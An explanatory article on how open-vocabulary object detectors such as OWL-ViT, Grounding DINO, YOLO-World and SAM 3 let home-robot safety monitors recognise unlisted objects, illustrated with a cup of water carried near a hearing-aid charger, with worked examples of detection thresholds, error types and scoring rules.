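# Open-vocabulary object detectors and the safety vocabulary of home robots

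## What a home robot's safety vocabulary is

A home robot moves among people's belongings, and engineers can give it a safety monitor to keep it from doing damage. The monitor is software that checks the robot's state or planned action against safety rules while the robot runs. A safety filter is a safety monitor that also replaces an unsafe command with a similar safe one. The rules can only refer to objects, properties and relations that the robot can recognise, and these make up its safety vocabulary. Most robots recognise objects with a detector, a model that draws a box around each object in a camera image and names it. A detector can usually name only the kinds of object covered by its training data. Open-vocabulary detectors take the names as text at runtime, without retraining, so they might let a monitor protect objects that nobody had listed when the robot left the factory.

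Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of water across a kitchen counter under the rule "do not carry liquids over electronics". A hearing-aid charger, a small plastic case that no designer listed, is on the counter. The rule is slightly reworded from *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a safety filter that kept a cup of water out of the space above a laptop but let a dry sponge pass through it. The charger is a harder case than the laptop, which appears on nearly every list of household objects. A spill into the charger could leave its owner without working hearing aids.

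### How a rule becomes checkable

Software cannot check an English sentence directly, so engineers break the rule into atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false at each moment and that do not divide into simpler ones. Two will do for the cup:

- *liquid*: the robot is holding an open vessel with liquid in it
- *over*: the held object is above an electronic device

A labelling function then assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true in it, and all other propositions are false in that state. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, write this function as $L: X \to 2^{AP}$, where $X$ is the set of possible states, $AP$ is the set of atomic propositions and $2^{AP}$ is the set of all subsets of $AP$. The state can include the robot's surroundings, so "There is a cup on the table" can be a proposition,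 and its truth value can change when a person moves the cup.

Linear temporal logic adds operators for time. The one that matters most for safety is $\mathbf{G}$, "always". With $\neg$ for "not" and $\wedge$ for "and", the rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{liquid} \wedge \mathit{over})$$

As the arm crosses the counter, the labelling function produces a sequence such as {*liquid*}, {*liquid*}, {*liquid*, *over*}, and the third entry breaks the rule.

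*MANIGUARD* (2026) describes runtime verification as compiling formulas of this sort into monitors that process a stream of observations and flag violations. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) did this for household manipulation by turning each formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that updates its state once per time step. The automaton for the cup rule needs two states, "no violation so far" and "violated", and it never leaves the second. Rules about order need more states. For example, one *SafeManip* rule forbids touching clean things after contamination until the robot has sanitised, so its automaton needs a state that records the contamination.

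### Where the detector comes in

The proposition *over* hides most of the difficulty. Written out, it is

$$\mathit{over} = \bigvee_{i \in D} (\mathit{electronic}_i \wedge \mathit{above}_i)$$

where $D$ is the set of objects the robot has currently detected and $\bigvee$ means "for at least one of these". The robot can work out *above* from geometry once it has a location for the object. It can only work out *electronic* if it has some idea what the object is.

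In theory, the labelling function takes the true state of the world as its input. Huang and colleagues come close to this because they take their propositions from a simulator, which holds the exact position and type of every object. A physical robot has to work from camera images instead. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that even a simple statement such as "the gripper is holding the object" then needs a classifier, a detector or a hand-built feature extractor. Each of these can be wrong in its own way, and adding a new concept to the rules may require a new module.

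A detector returns boxes, each with a name and a confidence score. To get a true-or-false answer, the designer also picks a score threshold above which a detection counts as real. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the charger scores 0.62 in one frame. It enters $D$, and *over* can become true. If its score drops to 0.47 in the next frame, perhaps because the arm's shadow has fallen on it, the charger leaves $D$ and *over* becomes false, though nothing on the counter has moved.

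Kapoor and colleagues give an example of the same mechanism. Their monitor compares whole camera images with reference images of an object that the gripper has not grasped, and it applies a threshold to the distance between them instead of to a detection score. With the threshold at 0.409, distances of 0.327, 0.374 and 0.403 satisfy the proposition and a distance of 0.427 violates it. The last two distances come from neighbouring frames, and the difference of 0.024 between them determines whether the monitor raises an alert.

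A robot usually needs one more step to get from an object's name to a safety rule. Most detectors return "laptop" rather than "electronic device", so something else has to connect laptops to electronics. Huang and colleagues wrote their rules over properties such as "fragile" and built a table that links 220 object categories and 42 kinds of fixture to 60 properties. Brunke and colleagues asked a large language model which spatial relations were unsafe for each pair of held object and scene object. For a cup of water in a scene with a laptop, the unsafe set contains the pair (laptop, above). Both methods spare the designer from writing a separate rule for every object, but neither helps with an object that never gets a usable name.

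### What a fixed list of classes leaves out

Researchers train and score conventional detectors on "a fixed, known set of categories" (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019, *LVIS*). COCO, the most popular benchmark for common objects at the time, has 80 categories. Gupta et al. built LVIS to widen the range, and its full release has 1,203.

The long class list in Ultralytics' *LVIS Dataset*, a documentation page from a company that makes detection software, includes many household objects, such as "laptop computer", "thermostat", "electric shaver" and "inhaler", but neither a charger nor a hearing aid. The nearest entries are probably "earphone", "headset", "battery", "cellular telephone" and "wall socket". A detector with this fixed list has no output that means "hearing-aid charger", so a rule about hearing-aid chargers would never apply.

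Being on the list is also a weaker guarantee than it looks, because many categories have few training images. *MosaicFusion* (2023) reports that 405 LVIS categories appear in more than 100 training images, 461 appear in 11 to 100, and 337, more than a quarter of the vocabulary, appear in ten or fewer.

A system can be limited to a fixed list of names even when its parts accept free text. Brunke and colleagues divided the scene into objects and computed an embedding (a vector that represents content) for each one. They gave each object the category name from the ScanNet200 dataset with the closest text embedding. The model could have compared the objects with any phrase, but the candidate names all came from that dataset, so the charger would have received the closest wrong name.

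Supplying names at runtime changes who can extend the vocabulary and when. The owner could type "hearing-aid charger" on the day it arrives, or a language model could propose the name after reading a shopping list. The set $D$ can grow without a change to the formula. Somebody or something still has to come up with the name, and the choice of words is now an input that can be good or bad. LVIS avoids that problem by grouping synonyms, so that "cellphone", "mobile phone" and "smart phone" are one class, but a text query has no such grouping built in.

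### Three errors and what they do to the cup

A detector can miss an object, report one that is not there, or give an object the wrong name. All three errors lower its benchmark score, but they have quite different effects when a robot is working at a kitchen counter.

If the detector misses the charger, $D$ contains no charger, *over* stays false, and the monitor reports that the rule holds while water passes above the device. The form of the rule determines whether a recognition failure permits a dangerous action or blocks a harmless one. A prohibition that depends on an object's presence permits the dangerous action when the detector misses the object. *SafeManip* also has a rule that the robot may reach into a cabinet only when the door is fully open, and failing to recognise the open door blocks a harmless action. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai,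 Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating unresolved facts "as unknown rather than safe". That seems right for a box with an uncertain name, but it is much harder to apply to an object that produced no box, because the robot has no record that anything is unresolved.

A false detection makes the robot stop or take a detour around empty counter. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, treat false detections by self-driving cars mainly as a reliability problem, because they may interrupt the service, whereas missed objects endanger people. For an arm carrying water, a false detection can also be a safety problem, because a sudden stop can spill the water. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, triggered emergency stops on a real arm holding a cylinder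 of water 8 cm across, and set 5° as the largest allowed tilt of the water's surface. Stops that took no account of the liquid produced tilts from 8.3° to more than 26°. In a container that wide, water climbs about 3.5 mm up the wall at 5° and about 2 cm at 26°, so a nearly full cup would spill. Their own controller kept the tilt at or near the limit. It lengthened the stop from about 0.7 seconds to roughly 1 second for one of the two starting motions, and didn't lengthen it for the other. So a monitor that triggers a hard stop for a laptop that isn't there may cause the spill that the rule exists to prevent. An owner who sees a false stop every day will also probably switch the monitor off.

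How much a wrong name matters depends on which rules it triggers. If the detector calls the charger an "earphone", the property table still classes it as electronics, and the robot keeps the cup away from it. If the detector calls it a "coaster", the rule about electronics no longer applies, and the robot may follow a different rule, such as "put drinks down only on coasters", and put the cup on the charger, which is worse than if it had not detected the charger at all. Naming errors are therefore dangerous roughly when they change a property that the rules depend on, but an ordinary accuracy score gives every naming error the same weight.

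Detecting objects is only part of applying a safety rule. Tsai and colleagues note that a robot should move a cup of water differently from an empty cup near electronics. A bounding box around the cup does not show whether it contains water.

### Recall, precision and AP50

To count errors, researchers need a test for when a box is right. *Deep object detection for waterbird monitoring using aerial imagery* (2022) uses the standard test, which counts a box as right if its score exceeds the threshold, its name matches, and it overlaps the true box sufficiently. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the true box is 40 by 40 pixels and a predicted box of the same size is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the overlap is 0.6. At 20 pixels off, the overlap falls to 0.33.

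The usual pass mark of 0.5 is only loosely suited to a monitor. A predicted box that covers just the left half of the charger has an overlap of exactly 0.5, so it passes even though half the device is unprotected. The box that is 20 pixels off fails, though a monitor with a generous margin around each box could have used it.

Recall is the share of objects present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct. Suppose a set of test images contains four electronic devices: a laptop, a phone, a charger and a radio. The detector returns five boxes labelled "electronic device", listed here in order of score. The last two columns show recall and precision when the threshold is set just below the score in each row.

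| Box drawn around | Score | Correct? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.90 | yes | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Phone | 0.80 | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Soap dish | 0.60 | no | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Charger | 0.40 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bread bin | 0.20 | no | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The radio never gets a box, so recall cannot rise above 0.75 at any threshold.

Average precision condenses the table into one number. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give the formula as

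$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are recall and precision at the $n$-th threshold. Only the rows where recall rises contribute, so the example gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. With the pass mark for overlap at one half, this number is called AP50.

A safety monitor runs at a single confidence threshold, not an average over many. At 0.5, the detector in the table protects the laptop and the phone but leaves the charger exposed, and a false detection makes the robot steer around a soap dish. At 0.3, it also protects the charger, with no additional false detections. The detector's AP50 is the same at both settings because AP50 summarizes performance across thresholds.

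If every score in the table were halved, AP50 would still be 0.69, because it depends on how the detector ranks its boxes and the order would not change. But no box would reach a threshold of 0.5, so recall at that threshold would be zero. A designer who picks a detector by its AP50 and copies a threshold from an earlier model could end up with a monitor that never intervenes.

LVIS results also average over all categories. Gupta and colleagues chose to have their challenge server return only the overall figure, partly because scores for rare categories rest on so few examples that they are unstable. This is sensible for ranking detectors, but the overall score may be very weak evidence of how well a detector finds electronics, let alone chargers. Average precision also counts an object under the cup the same as one at the far end of the room. Ceccarelli and Montecchi re-scored nine driving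 detectors, giving more weight to objects likely to collide with the car, and in several settings the detectors with the best standard scores were no longer the preferable ones. Timing matters too, since a correct box that arrives after the cup has crossed the charger comes too late to protect it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes detection time in its score for a similar reason.

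A designer can use a count of errors at the setting the robot will run. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) includes such counts for a robot that classified whole images as hazardous or not. Over 196 images, it flagged 82 real hazards, missed 15, raised 20 false alarms and correctly passed 79, for a recall of about 85% and a precision of about 80%. The designer can then decide whether missing 15 of 97 hazards is tolerable.

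Counts of this kind can also be used to compute the probability that the whole system satisfies a temporal-logic formula. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) does this by combining a model of the controller with a table of how often a classifier confuses each class with each other class. Its example is a car near a pedestrian, but the method would also suit the cup. The hard part is modeling how errors combine over time. If a detector found the charger in 75% of frames and its misses were independent, the chance of missing it in ten frames in a row would be about one in a million. But misses of an unfamiliar object are unlikely to be independent, because the same charger under the same light gives nearly the same image each time, so the true figure could be closer to one in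 four.

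## How a detector answers a text query

An open-vocabulary detector converts a phrase such as "hearing-aid charger" into a list of numbers, converts parts of the camera image into lists of the same length, and measures how well the lists match. The phrase is a prompt, and the prompts for one image make up the detector's query list. Designs differ in where the matching happens and in what the software does with the result. What the software does with the result matters a lot for a safety monitor, because some designs give every object a name from the query list, while others can leave an object unnamed.

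### A shared space for pictures and words

Most of these detectors build on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. The match between a picture vector $u$ and a text vector $v$ is their cosine similarity,

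$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Before training, the similarities are meaningless. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text and trained both encoders on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each step of this contrastive training raises the similarity of the true pairs in the batch and lowers that of the other billion or so possible pairings. Nobody has to label the objects in the images, so the method can use far more data than conventional detector training.

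To classify a photo, CLIP encodes the name of every candidate class and picks the name whose vector is closest to the photo's. On ImageNet, a standard test of photo classification, CLIP was right 76.2% of the time. That matched the accuracy of a well-known conventional network, although CLIP used none of the 1.28 million labelled examples that network was trained on.

An object's name alone can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues note that ImageNet has separate "crane" classes for the machine and the bird. In a kitchen, "charger" can also mean the large decorative plate that goes under a dinner plate. Putting the name into the sentence "A photo of a ..." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. However, *Pro-Bench* (Nwankwo, Alaran and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detector configurations and found that short category labels worked best for 10 of them.

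CLIP produces one vector for the whole picture. It might score "a kitchen counter with a charger on it" above other captions, but it doesn't give the charger's location, which a monitor needs.

### One box for every patch

Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022) got locations out of a CLIP-style model with very few changes, in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*. Their detector, OWL-ViT, uses an image encoder that cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each patch. A CLIP-style model normally pools these vectors into one. OWL-ViT keeps them separate and works as follows:

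1. The image encoder divides a picture of 768 by 768 pixels into patches of 32 by 32, which gives 576 patch vectors.
2. A small network predicts one box from each patch vector, starting from a box centred on the patch.
3. A single layer turns each patch vector into an embedding that the model can compare with text.
4. The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, without access to the image.
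5. The model compares every patch embedding with every prompt embedding, and the software keeps the boxes that score above the threshold.

When the query list contains "laptop" and "hearing-aid charger", the detector outputs 576 boxes per image and scores each box against both queries. In images of most counters, nearly all of these scores should be low.

The prompt embeddings don't depend on the image, so a robot can compute them once and store them. Minderer and colleagues say this allows thousands of prompts per image. For the same reason, the query doesn't have to be text. An owner could photograph the charger and use the photo's embedding instead of a phrase, which might work better than any wording for a device with an obscure name. In a test on COCO categories held out of training, searching with one example image reached an AP50 of 41.8, against 26.0 for the best earlier method.

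Minderer and colleagues trained the encoders on 3.6 billion image-text pairs, or started from CLIP's encoders, and then trained the whole detector on about 2 million images with labelled boxes. Because one object can have several correct labels in large detection datasets, they trained a separate yes-or-no score for each prompt, so that a high score for one name doesn't lower the others. They also paired each training image with at least 50 names of things that were absent or presumed absent, which taught the model to give those names low scores.

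OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT, learns from the boxes and names that OWL-ViT puts on a very large set of web images (Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter, 2026). In *Identifying the Unknown*, which also presents a rival system, Allgeuer and colleagues argue that this self-training mostly consolidates what OWL-ViT could already recognise. That seems right for an object that OWL-ViT never detects, because there are then no labels to learn from. It seems less right for an object that OWL-ViT finds only in clear, close-up photos, where extra examples could plausibly help with harder views.

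### Mixing the words in early

OWL-ViT combines the text and the image only at the last step. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) combines them near the start. An image network produces more than 10,000 vectors for different places and scales in the picture. BERT, a language model trained only on text, produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the query list, up to 256 tokens. Several layers then update the image vectors using the text vectors, and the text vectors using the image vectors, so the model's representation of the counter already depends on the user's query.

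The model next picks candidate locations. For image vectors $x_i$ and text vectors $t_j$, it computes

$$m_i = \max_j \; x_i \cdot t_j$$

and keeps the 900 locations with the highest $m_i$. Six further layers refine a box for each candidate, drawing on the image and the text again. Finally, the model scores each candidate against every token.

The selection step always returns 900 candidates, however poor they are. If the only prompt is "hearing-aid charger" and the counter is bare, 900 candidates still go through to scoring, and only the threshold keeps them out of the monitor's list of objects. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes produces false positives.

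A detector that scores an object against each token in a query has to combine those scores into one decision about the phrase. For the query "hearing-aid charger", a phone charger may match "charger" strongly and "hearing" weakly. If one strong match were enough, the software would report the phone charger as a hearing-aid charger. That error wouldn't matter for a monitor that protects all electronics, but a robot told to fetch the hearing-aid charger might bring the wrong thing.

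Grounding DINO takes the query list as one long text. Liu and colleagues block the text network from relating one category name to another, so adding "sponge" doesn't change how the network initially reads "laptop". But all the names still influence the same image vectors and compete for the same 900 places, so adding a name can change the results for names already on the list, which can't happen in OWL-ViT. Test results for Grounding DINO with ten names may therefore not hold when an eleventh is added, which complicates testing a safety vocabulary that is supposed to grow after the robot is sold.

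Early mixing seems to help accuracy. When Liu and colleagues removed it from a small version of the model, average precision on LVIS fell from 16.1 to 13.1. The model is weaker on unusual objects. A version trained on more data scored 32.7 on frequent LVIS categories but 18.1 on rare ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that detectors with this general architecture share the problem.

### Cutting out masks and naming them

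A segmenter returns a mask, the exact set of pixels an object covers, instead of a box. This can help a monitor, since a box around a coiled charging cable contains mostly counter.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe OVSeg, a CLIP-based segmenter, in *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP*. The MaskFormer network proposes masks. For each mask, the software crops the picture, blanks out the background, passes the crop to CLIP and compares the result with a list of names. MaskFormer also computes its own embedding for each mask and compares it with the same names, and OVSeg combines the two answers.

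Liang and colleagues tested which half of this process was weaker by measuring the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 150 categories. The overlap was only 20.1% with perfect masks and ordinary CLIP doing the naming, but 66.5% with MaskFormer's imperfect masks and perfect naming. Naming was therefore the weaker half. They attribute this to the blanked-out crops, which look very different from the photos CLIP learned from.

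They tried to fix this by training CLIP further on masked crops. Training on 965,000 crops from 171 labelled categories made the model worse at other categories. Matching masks to nouns in ordinary captions worked better, even though the matches were noisier. The captions gave 1.3 million mask-noun pairs with 27,000 different nouns, including some, such as "teapot", that were not among the labelled categories. The best resulting model reached 29.6% on the 150 categories, but 9.0% on a longer list of 847.

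*Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Decoupled One-Pass Network*, a 2023 paper, describes a method that runs CLIP once on the whole picture, rather than on crops, and pools the features inside each mask.

### Detectors built for speed

*Real-time open-vocabulary perception for mobile robots on edge devices* (2025) timed several detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to fit inside a robot. After optimisation, the smallest OWL-ViT took about 10 milliseconds per image and the largest took about 196. A cup moving at half a metre per second would travel 5 mm while the smallest model processed an image and about 10 cm while the largest did. But in Minderer and colleagues' tests, the large model was better at detecting unusual objects. On rare LVIS categories whose boxes they had kept out of training, the large CLIP-based version scored 31.2 and the small one 18.9.

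*YOLO-World* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2024) saves time by encoding the queries in advance. The user writes the query list, CLIP's text encoder converts it to vectors once, and the software builds those vectors into the detector's weights, so the text encoder doesn't have to run on the robot. On a V100, an older data-centre processor, the model handled 52 images per second with an average precision of 35.4 on LVIS. The smallest version took 26 milliseconds on the Jetson, but without the optimisation that OWL-ViT had received, so the timings don't show which design is faster.

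If the list is encoded in advance, names can be added "at runtime" only in a limited sense, because a computer must run the text encoder and update the detector before a new name takes effect.

YOLO-World also stores one vector per phrase, however long. *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) points out that this stops the detector from matching individual words to attributes, positions and relations, as in "the white case to the left of the kettle". The paper's model compares the image with every word vector and still lets the robot store the text in advance.

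*YOLOE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), unlike YOLO-World, does not mix text and image inside the detector. A small extra network adjusts the text vectors during training, and the software then folds the result into an ordinary YOLO output layer. The small version scored 3.5 points higher on LVIS than the comparable YOLO-World and ran 1.4 times as fast on a T4 processor. YOLOE also accepts an example region in place of text, and it can run without a prompt, taking names from a built-in vocabulary. *YOLOE-26* (2026) brings the same three modes to a newer YOLO design.

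### SAM 3's separate check for presence

In the designs above, the detector has to judge, for each candidate region, both whether the object in the prompt is there and exactly where its edges are. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), at Meta, argue in *SAM 3* that these two tasks conflict, because recognising an object often takes context from the whole picture, while drawing its outline takes close attention to one spot.

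SAM 3 therefore computes one presence score for the whole image, an estimate of the probability that the object in the prompt appears anywhere in it. Each candidate region gets its own score on the assumption that the object is present, and the final score is the product:

$$\text{score}_i = P(\text{present}) \times P(\text{region } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{present})$$

Suppose the region around the charger gets a score of 0.8 and the presence score is 0.6. The product is 0.48, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the detector doesn't report the charger. No final score can exceed the presence score, so when the presence score is below the threshold, the detector discards every region for that prompt, however well each one matches. This should reduce false detections on an empty counter, but a low presence score can also hide every charger that is actually there.

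The presence score had a small measured effect. In shorter training runs, adding it raised Carion and colleagues' main score from 50.7 to 52.2. It slightly lowered their score for locating objects in images that contain them, from 65.4 to 63.4, and these are the images in which a monitor has something to protect.

The training data may matter more. Carion and colleagues labelled 5.2 million images with 4 million different phrases, using people and AI models to check the labels. They included "hard negatives", which are phrases for things that were not in the picture but that the model was likely to confuse with something that was. For example, "hearing-aid charger" might be a hard negative for a photo of a soap dish. In their main evaluation, they also ignored every prediction that scored below 0.5, to reward models whose scores are usable at a fixed threshold.

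The model accepts short noun phrases, such as "striped cat", and isn't meant for long descriptions. It can also take a box around an example object. On LVIS images that contained the object, one example box gave an average precision of 76.0, compared with 54.7 for text alone. But the example came from the test image itself, so the result doesn't show how well a photo of the charger taken the day it arrived would work a month later under different light.

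SAM 3 took 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a data-centre processor far more powerful than anything in a home robot. On video, it ran in near real time while tracking about five objects. Meta's *SAM 3.1* adds a shared memory for tracking many objects together.

### When no name on the list fits

Suppose the robot's query list is "coaster", "laptop", "sponge" and "mug", and the charger is on the counter. The software compares its embedding of the region around the charger with the four names. Illustrative similarities would be 0.24 for "coaster", 0.22 for "laptop", 0.20 for "sponge" and 0.19 for "mug", so none of the names is a good match.

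A best-name system converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity to name $k$, and $\tau$ is a number, learned in training, that controls how sharply the system favours the most similar name. Radford and colleagues limited CLIP's sharpness to the equivalent of $\tau = 0.01$. At that setting "coaster" gets 86%, "laptop" 12% and the other two about 2% between them. The system reports a coaster with apparent confidence, but the 86% only means that "coaster" matched better than three other poor candidates. It would still report a coaster if it required a share of at least 0.5.

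An independent-score system asks about each name separately. *Video OWL-ViT* (2023) describes OWL-ViT's version, which scales and shifts each similarity and then trains the result as a yes-or-no answer:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s_k + \beta)}}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = -28$, which are also illustrative values, "coaster" scores 0.02 and the others score lower. No score passes 0.5, so the detector reports nothing.

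The table shows what happens to the same charger when the owner adds one name to the original four.

| Added name and its similarity | Best name and its share | Independent score of that name | Independent result at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Coaster, 0.86 | 0.02 | No detection |
| "Earphone", 0.26 | Earphone, 0.86 | 0.12 | No detection |
| "Hearing-aid charger", 0.29 | Hearing-aid charger, 0.99 | 0.73 | Charger detected |
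| "Hearing-aid charger", 0.27 | Hearing-aid charger, 0.95 | 0.27 | No detection |

Both systems fail with the original list. The best-name system may send the cup to the charger because the charger looks like a coaster, and the independent-score system lets the cup pass over the charger. The first failure is probably worse because the wrong name makes the robot apply the wrong rule.

Independent scores are sometimes less safe than a forced choice. In the second row, the forced choice labels the charger "earphone", which is wrong but still counts as electronics, so the robot keeps the cup away. The independent scores leave the charger unprotected. In the last row, a shadow has lowered the similarity from 0.29 to 0.27. This barely affects the best-name system, but the independent score drops from 0.73 to 0.27 and the charger drops off the monitor's list. Forcing a choice works well only when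 the list has the right name or one with the same safety properties, and a designer can't count on that always being true in somebody's home.

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would recover the charger in the last row, but it would also admit any soap dish whose similarity to "hearing-aid charger" is above about 0.269. Independent scores allow the detector to report nothing, but it may still report a match when there is none.

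Because the scores are independent, two names can both pass for the same object, and a safety monitor can then apply the more cautious rule. In a best-name system, the names share a fixed total, so a higher score for one leaves less for the rest. SAM 3's masks are independent too. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) describes them as a separate probability at every pixel for each prompt, so the masks for "coaster" and "hearing-aid charger" can overlap.

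Some systems fall in between. One of OVSeg's two branches adds a learned "no object" entry to the list. If that entry had a similarity of 0.25 in the first row of the table, it would win with 70%, and "coaster" would drop to 26%. However, Liang and colleagues trained the entry alongside 171 labelled categories, so it may partly mean "nothing from those categories". It would then match the charger for the wrong reason, because chargers were not among the 171. Brunke and colleagues' robot simply chose the best-matching name.

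### Accepting a word is different from knowing it

A text encoder accepts made-up words. CLIP's encoder splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of about 49,000, so it can turn "florbit" into a vector as easily as "laptop". The software then measures how similar the vector is to each image region and compares the scores with the threshold as usual, without giving an error message. An owner who types "hearing-aid charger" and sees the phrase appear in the robot's settings therefore can't tell whether the detector can recognize one.

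Whether the phrase does anything depends on what the model saw in training, and the designs differ a great deal here.

| Model | Where its text encoder comes from | Boxes or masks in training | Naming rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs | None | Best name |
| OWL-ViT | 3.6 billion image-text pairs, or CLIP | About 2 million images | Independent scores |
| Grounding DINO | BERT, trained on text alone | Detection, grounding and caption datasets | Independent scores |
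| OVSeg | CLIP | 118,000 images with 171 categories, plus masks matched to caption nouns | Best name, with "no object" in one branch |
| YOLO-World | CLIP | About 1.4 million images, plus 246,000 captioned images in some versions | Independent scores |
| YOLOE | MobileCLIP, a smaller relative of CLIP | The same detection and grounding datasets as YOLO-World | Independent scores |
| SAM 3 | Perception Encoder, an image-text model | 5.2 million images with 4 million phrases, plus machine-labelled images | Independent scores times presence |

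YOLO-World can accept a text query without having learned to detect the object it describes. Its text encoder comes from CLIP, and Cheng and colleagues kept it frozen during training, so "hearing-aid charger" probably gets a vector near those for "hearing aid" and "phone charger". But the image half of the model, a YOLO network, learned to produce matching vectors from the images in the right-hand part of the table. Their largest detection dataset has 365 categories, and the grounding data adds phrases from image descriptions. If few of those images show anything like the charger, the YOLO network has had little training in matching it to the right text.

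Allgeuer and colleagues make this argument about YOLO-World and YOLOE in general. They cite an image-tagging model whose developers extracted a vocabulary from 14 million captions and ended up with 4,585 tags, about a thousand of which they had added by hand. If 14 million captions yield so few well-supported concepts, they reason, a detector trained on under 1.6 million images can't have learned very many. Their general conclusion seems right, though the comparison is a bit rough. A list of tags isn't the same as the set of objects a model can find, and CLIP's text encoder carries over some knowledge of related words.

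OWL-ViT is the best evidence that a detector can find objects for which it has never seen a labelled box. Its large model scored 31.2 on rare LVIS categories, not far below its overall 34.6. It had very likely seen many of these objects in captioned photos, though, so they were less novel to it than a device that rarely appears in photos at all would be. *VL-DINO* (2026), which also draws on CLIP, reports 41.8 on rare LVIS categories with a slightly different scoring method.

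SAM 3 handles a much wider range of phrases, but its accuracy still depends on what its training images cover. Carion and colleagues left food and drink images out of training, then added them back in stages, and accuracy on food and drink rose as they added more. Images that the system had labelled without human help worked nearly as well as human-checked ones once there were enough of them. A manufacturer that recognised the need could perhaps add images of medical devices in the same way.

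The owner can test detection of a single object, such as the charger, by adding the phrase to the robot's query list. The robot can then look at the charger from several angles under the kitchen's usual lighting and report the scores. If most scores are below the threshold, the phrase is not usefully part of the robot's safety vocabulary, even though it is in the settings.

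## The case that text queries widen what a robot can protect

The argument for text-queried detectors in robot safety starts from the fact that danger depends on context, as with the dry sponge and the cup of water. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that treats a wet-floor sign as an ordinary obstacle and may steer around it through the puddle. They argue that designers can't write every safety rule in advance, because robots will meet situations nobody planned for. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, add that rules also come from the people around the robot and change over time, as when a nurse asks a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed.

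Language models can name many of these hazards when asked. A text-queried detector can then look for whatever the language model names, without retraining. Engineers already have good methods for keeping a robot out of a region whose location is known. Proponents conclude that a robot built from these parts could protect things its designers never listed. Protecting the hearing-aid charger would require the language model to identify the danger, the detector to find the charger, and the controller to keep the cup away from it.

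### What language models know about household hazards

For each held object, Brunke and colleagues asked GPT-4o for rules on which positions were unsafe, how cautiously the arm should approach each object in the scene, and whether the gripper could rotate freely.

Brunke and colleagues tested the model on a set of more than 50 correct rules. When they asked for all the rules in one prompt, it found 78% of them, and only 29% of the rules it returned were correct. When they asked about one pair of objects at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of the rules it returned were correct. The second method's errors were mostly unnecessary rules rather than missed hazards, which is probably better for a safety monitor, though each unnecessary rule restricts the robot's movement. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so these figures may be somewhat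 better than a robot would get in an unfamiliar home.

Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *SEMANTIC-METRIC BAYESIAN RISK FIELDS*, used a language model on a much larger scale. They had ChatGPT list objects found in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages, which gave 338 categories. ChatGPT then rated about 60,000 pairs of objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), with a reason for each rating, such as spillage or electrocution. Few designers would write that many ratings by hand. The categories include "chargers" and "phone charger", which LVIS lacks, so the hearing-aid charger would at least have a suitable category.

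A rating doesn't tell the robot how far away to stay. Chen and colleagues therefore combined it with distances measured in seven videos of a person moving objects around a table:

$$v(d, \phi) = P(\hat{d} < d \mid \text{safe}, \phi) \; P(\text{safe} \mid \phi)$$

Here $\phi$ is the pair of objects and $d$ is the distance between them in metres. The first factor comes from the videos and grows with distance. The second, $P$, comes from the language model's rating. To stop a bad rating from ruling out every distance, the method raises the second factor as the objects move apart, replacing $P$ with $1 - e^{-0.5d}(1 - P)$. The planner keeps the held object far enough away that $v$ is at least 0.1. If $P$ is zero, that distance is at least 21 cm, and more if the people in the videos kept the objects farther apart.

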